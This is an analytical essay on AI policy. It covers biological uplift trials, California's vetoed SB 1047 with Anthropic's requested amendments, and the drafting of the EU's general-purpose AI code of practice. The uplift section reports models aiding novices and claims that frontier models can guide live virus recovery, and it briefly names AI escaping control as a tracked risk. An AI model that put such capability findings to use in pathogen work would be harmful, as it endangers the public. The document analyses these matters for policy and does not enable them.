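The sharpest criticism of the warnings came from people who defended open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, an investor in AI start-ups and co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

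The July hearing partly supports this. Amodei said that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, but that their growth was on "a very dangerous path". He reasoned that a developer who discovers misuse can cut off the user or alter the model if it is closed, but not if it is open. The compulsory tests he proposed would have been harder for open models to pass. If a closed model gave dangerous answers, Anthropic could add a filter. Meta would have had to show that its model stayed safe after a user had removed the safeguards, which nobody knew how to do. So the rule would have burdened an important group of Anthropic's competitors, whether or not Amodei intended this.

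Hassabis denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and his departure did not fit the theory of a plot by large companies. Bengio had no model to sell and described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, yet he had urged the senators to prevent the release of more large pretrained models. The critics had interests too. Meta gave away its Llama models and would have lost from restrictions on them, and Ng invested in the kind of companies that build on free models.

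Both sides had something to gain, so the more useful objection concerned evidence. In early 2024 researchers including Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued that the risk of an open model should be measured as its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with search engines and other existing technology. Amodei's testimony had not made this comparison. The Commerce Department adopted the marginal-risk approach in July 2024, when it advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. Neither the voluntary commitments nor the executive order had restricted their release. The charge of capture therefore fails for 2023 by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because federal policy did not move in the direction the critics feared. The critics were right to ask for a comparison, which uplift trials are designed to provide.

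### What the trials measured

An uplift trial gives some people an AI model and others only the internet, sets both groups the same task and compares the results. OpenAI and the research institute RAND each published one in January 2024, and Anthropic reported another in May 2025. Two more appeared in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices tasks to do on a computer.

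| Trial | Participants | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers about creating a biological threat | With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither gain was statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 12 small teams in the main comparison | Attack plans, written over seven weeks | No statistically significant difference in how workable judges found the plans |
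| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 people | Plans for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |

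The two 2024 studies are now mainly of historical interest. They tested 2023 models, only on paper, and their results fit Amodei's description of those models as incomplete and unreliable helpers. Marcus objected that OpenAI's statistical correction for multiple comparisons had hidden a real effect, but even if he was right, the effect was small.

Anthropic's trial had more practical consequences. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with filters to block dangerous biological requests and tighter security around the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues name the uplift result as one factor in that decision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model required these safeguards, but had not established that it did. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Both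 companies accepted that such filters use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate biologists. The evidence was still thin. Anthropic had compared groups of ten people at most, using its own model and a task of its own design, and a high score for a written plan does not necessarily mean a high chance of carrying it out.

The laboratory trial was much stricter. Active Site, which ran it, registered its main measure in advance, assigned people to the two groups at random, and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

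So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they observed, a model that raised a novice's chance of success from roughly 7% to 12% would have produced a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. The results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

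### Why the computer and the laboratory disagree

Models that made novices four times as accurate on screen-based tasks helped them little at the bench, partly because laboratory work takes practical skill and partly because novices use AI badly. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it could show them how to do the physical work. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed novices using them. Their study's comparison with experts also somewhat favors the novices. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, but on most problems the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

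Another explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They found that models from mid-2025 had frequently recommended the wrong materials and methods, while models from 2026 were more accurate on the same points. If that is correct, the trial's result will go out of date faster than if lack of manual skill had been the only obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They draw on professional experience rather than measurement, but their argument is a good reason not to rely on inexperience as a defence.

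Automation may also reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on its set of tasks, which combine biology with software. One model also wrote and ran a working procedure on a laboratory robot.

These studies are more independent of the developers than Anthropic's 2023 work, but not fully independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped fund the laboratory trial. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, but no authority over the trial's design. The trial reported less danger than its funders' public statements might have suggested. This is some evidence of honesty, though a reassuring result also suits companies that would have to pay for safeguards. Scale AI, which helped run the computer study, sells data and testing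 services to AI developers.

### How the warning has held up

Amodei was broadly right that models would acquire the knowledge, and about when. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's authors recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That was less than two years after Amodei told the Senate that models could supply such expertise only unreliably. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September 2026, cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

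His larger claim, that AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out an attack, remains unsettled. At the two-year mark, the best laboratory evidence showed at most a modest effect on novices. It covered only part of the work, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and it cannot show what effect the models of 2026 would have. The size of the effect matters a great deal for policy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

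Experts may also be a greater concern than novices. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 study gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, although neither gain was statistically significant. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of risky biology research in which the users were scientists. Outsiders again had to rely on the company's account of what it had found in its users' conversations.

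Amodei's warning was about what could happen without safeguards, and developers have since added them, so the absence of a known AI-assisted biological catastrophe does not refute it. How well those safeguards work is uncertain. In the computer study, which mostly used models from before Anthropic's stricter tier, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

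Open models are a harder problem, since users can remove whatever safeguards the developer adds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, without laboratory work, that the American company ran before releasing Beam. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Defenders of open models had asked for this kind of marginal comparison, and it is a reasonable way to judge a single release. But it can't measure how much more capable models in general have become since 2023. If five successive releases each raised a novice's chances of success by 20% over the one before, together they would multiply those chances by about two and a half, although each release might have looked acceptable when it came out.

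## California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed duties comparable to those that Altman and Amodei had proposed to Congress. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a state law would have reached nearly all of them. In July, Anthropic asked in writing for a long list of changes, which anyone can compare with the text that the legislature passed in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

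### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, but only if the computing power cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth as many operations. A company that fine-tuned, or further trained, someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

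Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a safety framework with legal force. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Critical harms included:

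- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight.

The bill would have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year starting in 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on thresholds and audits. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, or 30% for later violations.

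Wiener said he only wanted to codify the testing that companies had already promised governments they would do, according to CalMatters (2024). The bill went further than those promises by banning the release of unreasonably risky models, but it was milder than the licensing Altman had requested because it did not require an agency to approve models before release.

### Who took which side

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the start-up incubator Y Combinator also opposed it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership in technology.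 The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Bengio and several former OpenAI employees also backed it.

Opponents argued that compliance costs would hurt start-ups. This objection was weak because the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. One prominent critic, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had a start-up with $230 million in funding (Fortune, 2024), so a single covered training run would have used more than two-fifths of that money.

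Their argument about open models was stronger. The original developer stayed responsible for copies that other people had altered, up to the fine-tuning threshold, and the Assembly committee itself doubted whether any developer could guarantee that such copies were safe. The committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. Somebody could therefore remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original training effort. Later amendments required developers to take only reasonable care to prevent this, but Meta, with its open models, would still have carried a heavier burden than a company that kept its models on its own servers.

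Meta would probably have started further behind in other ways too. Anthropic's list of developers that had already adopted safety frameworks included Anthropic itself, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a smaller company called Magic, but not Meta. Google and OpenAI joined the trade associations in opposing the bill, though they should have found it attractive as well if the wish to burden rivals had decided everyone's position. Carpenter and Moss's account predicts this alignment when an industry wants weaker regulation.

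### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. Under the California Legislature's July text, the state could seek penalties from a developer whose protocol fell short of the legal standard, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic wanted to replace most of this enforcement with liability after harm had occurred. Companies would decide what their protocols contained, but a developer would share liability for the damage from a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it.

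Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first attempt to apply it to a product "uncovered many ambiguities". A state agency that had never built a frontier model might choose the wrong rules. So in this case Anthropic mostly supplied a draft standard, supported by its own experience. Legislators could read every proposed change but could not check what had happened inside the company.

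Wiener amended the bill in the second half of August. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties mostly limited to actual harm, theft or imminent risk; court orders possible earlier | Partly adopted |
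| Count the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Listed as a relevant factor | Adopted |
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but its main duties went to an existing agency under a larger board | Partly adopted |
| Let that agency raise the computing threshold | The agency could raise or lower it | Partly adopted |
| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices for models and computing power | Dropped | Adopted |
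| Drop references to perjury | Dropped | Adopted |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has assessed it | Use solely for evaluation exempted | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the regulator | Published with redactions; attorney general could see the full version | Adopted |
| Require less exact and reproducible test plans | Developers record detailed tests before release, not before training | Partly adopted |
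| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Deletion no longer named as a remedy | Partly adopted |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Still covered, but they could use the developer's reporting channel | Partly adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Wider protection kept | Refused |
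| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm and exclude military uses | Catch-all kept, no general military exclusion | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept | Refused |

Anthropic was not the only source of these changes. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin credited start-ups and larger companies with raising the objection to uniform pricing. Some amendments also made the bill stricter, giving the state power to issue binding rules for auditors and moving the planned start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026.

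Under the August text, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop any violation. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The July text had allowed court orders only against models that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text removed that condition and left these orders to general California law, under which a court must find a threat of irreparable injury. The legislature gave up more on fines than Anthropic had requested. A developer that failed to publish a protocol might face a court order but no civil penalty, although Anthropic had been willing to keep enforcement for that failure.

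### Two letters on the same day

On 21 August Amodei sent Newsom a second letter for Anthropic (2024). He described the amended bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's version and wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He thought the greatest improvement was requiring every large developer to adopt a protocol and tell the truth about it, since nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. He thought companies like his could manage the burden. He was still worried about vague audit rules, the attorney general's power to seek court orders and the requests that the legislature had refused. He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so news reports of Anthropic's "support" overstated his position.

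OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board responsibility for weapons risks but proposed no change to any of the duties on developers.

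Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place for such a law but said it was paralysed. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would have backed the US AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and strengthened the AI workforce. None would have required OpenAI to test a model. OpenAI had consistently preferred federal rules, including the licence Altman had proposed. But with no federal law likely soon, its position in August 2024 amounted to a preference for voluntary commitments.

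### Expert advice or a weaker rule

Much of Anthropic's advice was good. Uniform prices for computing power would do nothing to prevent a biological attack. Training a frontier model can take months, and a developer that had to specify every test in advance might be stuck with outdated tests by the end. Officials without experience of such work could easily have missed this problem. Wiener called the amendments he accepted "very reasonable", and the public gained access to protocols that would have gone to a state office under the earlier text.

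Removing the penalties that applied before any harm occurred is harder to defend. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A pandemic could cause damage worth many times the value of any AI developer in 2024, and once a company is bankrupt, further damage costs it nothing. Anthropic saw an advantage in letting people who doubted catastrophic risk choose not to guard against it, "though they do so at their own peril", but most of the harm would have fallen on others. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said the changes loosened legal liability. Ari Kagan, a co-sponsor of the bill and co-founder of an AI company, told CalMatters that abolishing the Frontier Model Division had weakened the bill, but he still wanted it to pass.

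Anthropic's timetable also weakened its argument. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, so the danger could arrive before the rules. A year earlier, when the science was even less mature, he had asked Congress to make every new model pass safety tests before release. He might have trusted a federal body such as NIST more than a new state agency, but NIST would have faced the same immature science.

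Anthropic also asked for the bill's identity checks on cloud customers to be removed, saying they duplicated existing federal requirements. But the Commerce Department had only proposed such a rule, and it concerned foreign customers. The bill would have required the checks of companies such as Amazon and Google, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing power. The legislature kept the checks in the bill.

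The amendments look like expert advice with one serious concession to industry. Even if that concession counts as capture, it was the weak kind, since the final bill still contained compulsory audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, neither of which existed in American law. Anthropic later judged the bill more harshly, writing in 2025 that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued it. Amodei had told Newsom in August 2024 that the details of each protocol were up to the company, and this is closer to the final text than Anthropic's later description.

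### The veto

Anthropic had hoped a narrower bill would win broader support, but opposition grew. The state Senate had passed the original by 32 votes to 1 in May and approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems". Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

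Explaining his veto on 29 September, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules grounded in empirical evidence.

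Newsom's first criticism had some merit, because SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. But that was a reason to extend the bill, and extending it would have burdened some of the smaller companies whose innovation he wanted to protect. Senator Wiener's office complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The criticism about high-risk settings applies better to software that screens job applicants than to the dangers this bill addressed, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

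Industry opposition probably mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and in May he had warned against overregulation. Before his decision, KQED reported that he had recently signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia and that industry pressure might prevail. After the veto, he asked Li, who had campaigned against the bill, for advice on new rules. But he also said that he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, and he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

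By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the companies' intent is plain, and the decision went their way. It is less clear that their lobbying caused the veto, since elected Democrats and some academics had also urged one. It is also less clear that the veto went against the public interest, since that was what the two sides disputed.

Because of the veto, neither Anthropic's amendments nor the provisions it had failed to remove took effect. Some of its requests later appeared in the narrower Senate Bill 53, which followed a report by Newsom's expert working group. That bill gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

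## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and placed binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI had been lobbying on it since 2022. In May and June 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and spoke of the need for global regulation. But *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed, using documents TIME obtained from the European Commission, that his company had asked officials to weaken significant parts of the Act.

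### OpenAI's requests and the final text

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses and puts strict duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on "high-risk" ones, which include screening job applicants. General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly because customers can use them for almost anything. In 2022 legislators considered treating these systems as high-risk by default. Three OpenAI employees raised the matter with Commission officials that June. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though customers might use it in high-risk ways. Microsoft and Google also wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose a risky use rather than on those that built the model.

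The table compares OpenAI's requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Final text |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Adopted, but with separate duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| Drop a proposal to classify systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work | Dropped; providers must mark AI-generated content instead |
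| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | Exempts narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence decisions |
| Let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a new official assessment | Partly adopted: changes planned in the first assessment need no new one |

Most of these requests were reasonable. A model that drafts job descriptions does not obviously need the same paperwork as one that ranks applicants. The first request was riskier, because a customer of GPT-3 could not inspect its training data or repair its faults. A law that left every duty with customers would have included duties they could not meet. Legislators avoided this by creating a separate category for powerful general models, which OpenAI told TIME it had supported. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is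 hard to say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

OpenAI's white paper concerned GPT-3 and the image generator Dall-E 2, and predated ChatGPT. Wanting light rules for those two models is consistent with wanting licences for much more powerful ones. In May 2023, however, the month Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark. A Commission official recalled that at the 2022 meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

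### The objection from France and Germany

Smaller European developers wanted lighter rules too. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, and Aleph Alpha, a German company, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it.

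That December, negotiators agreed to keep binding duties but to reserve the heaviest for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the EU threshold and every model that Mistral or Aleph Alpha had released well below it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl, calls the outcome a severe weakening because negotiators left important details to a voluntary code.

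The two companies' position fits Carpenter and Moss's observation that large and small firms can easily unite behind weaker regulation, rather than the theory that only the largest developers seek to shape AI law. The smaller firms also had a plausible public argument that Europe would gain little from safety rules that left it wholly dependent on American models. The compromise met much of that concern by exempting the smaller firms until they reached the frontier. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later said that Europe's key problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation.

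### Duties for models with systemic risk

Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of some open models are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it is equally capable, which addresses part of Newsom's complaint about laws based only on size.

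Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, and open models get no exemption from them. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are broad enough that two companies could read them very differently. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which details how a developer can comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary, and that signatories can show compliance by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Developers who don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

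### How the code uses the companies' frameworks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out procedures for systemic risk in a chapter on safety and security. The sequence resembles the one in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A developer identifies the dangers, tests for them, compares the results with thresholds chosen in advance, adds safeguards and decides whether to continue.

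| Step | Usual practice in company frameworks | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write the framework | The company publishes it and can rewrite it | The regulator receives the unredacted text and every update |
| Choose the risks | Mostly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control | Radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and a search for other systemic risks |
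| Test the model | Dangerous-capability evaluations, mostly by the company's own staff | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Set thresholds | The company chooses them | Thresholds must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached |
| Protect the model | Filters against misuse, and security for the weights | Security must cover at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing |
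| Decide on release | The company decides | The company still decides, but must justify the decision in a report to the regulator |
| Report incidents | Few fixed deadlines | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The code relies on the companies most for its risk thresholds. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable, but it sets the criteria for acceptability itself. The regulator can challenge weak criteria, but it has to know enough to recognise them. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI*, the final version also removed detail about what a risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The obvious way to fill those gaps is with the developers' existing practice.

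The code deferred less to companies in its choice of risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked. Three months later the code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google DeepMind added it to its own framework that September. The rules on outside testing also go well beyond what companies had promised. A developer must use independent evaluators before release unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, it must give some outside researchers free access for testing, including to versions with few safeguards.

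The public receives only summaries of frameworks and model reports, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Most outsiders will therefore have to trust the regulator's reading of the full documents.

### The dispute over the drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, chaired one of the drafting groups. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written the paper with Kolt on what developers should report to governments. The experts published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice*.

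Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, and that nearly half of the companies on the reported list were American. Other participants attended crowded online meetings, where they voted on questions they had submitted in advance and reacted with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

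Some special access for model providers was justified, because the Act lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up the code, with civil society in a supporting role, and the drafters needed to know whether a test was feasible. But nobody else could hear and answer what the companies said. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office did not circulate the minutes of the provider workshops, despite committing to do so. Short deadlines made this worse for groups with only one or two people following the process. Wagner's account of information capture predicts this problem.

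The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the industry. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought a second firm, and the third, a think tank, had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. The firms mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. But a summary of several hundred submissions can affect what a drafter notices, so the Commission should have said how it had checked for conflicts of interest.

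Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunities through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim of equal opportunities is hard to reconcile with workshops held only for providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. This addresses any suggestion that the companies wrote the code, but not the complaint about who could speak to the people drafting it.

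Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Oueslati made a more serious allegation about the last weeks, writing in June 2025 that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament then protested that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. Regnier's denial dates from April, so it does not address these allegations.

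### What changed between the drafts

The drafts did move towards the companies' positions in several places. The third draft dropped numerical performance indicators. A duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. In the clearest case, Microsoft and Google each asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one.

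Carpenter's test of capture, a departure from a statute's intent, is easier to apply here than in California because the code implements an existing law. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Civil society groups, in a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, CDT (2025), cited an engineering consortium's list of hazards as proof that developers could identify such risks in practice. But the definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and a much smaller model can discriminate against job applicants. The final code still requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. The change is the strongest evidence of capture in the episode, but the drafters had a legal argument for it that did not depend on the companies'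 wishes.

The code may also depart from the Act on energy. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly excuses them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*.

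The companies had less success with the most safety-relevant provisions. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Outside evaluation stayed in the final code, which the industry association CCIA Europe still called too prescriptive. The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission against the code, and the Commission itself had made competitiveness a priority, so it would be difficult to separate the companies' influence from these other pressures.

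Because the code was voluntary, developers had additional leverage. The Commission badly wanted signatures, and if the leading companies had all refused to sign, it would have been left with a code that nobody used. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more power than it was using, because it could make the code generally valid across the EU without any company's agreement.

### Who signed

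The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic welcomed the code's emphasis on transparency and safety. Google signed despite saying that the Act and the code might slow European AI development. Mistral signed even though its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act days before the code appeared.

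Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. The company said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta had announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the text was final, so objections to the final wording cannot fully explain it. Its largest open model of 2024 was above the 10²⁵ threshold, and duties that continue after release are harder to meet with an open model. No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories either.

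Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already did much of what the safety chapter requires. Their head start over rivals was smaller than it had been in California, because Meta and xAI had also published frameworks or drafts by early 2025. Google had opposed the California bill, and it also lobbied for a weaker code, despite any interest it had in burdening rivals.

### Enforcement since August 2026

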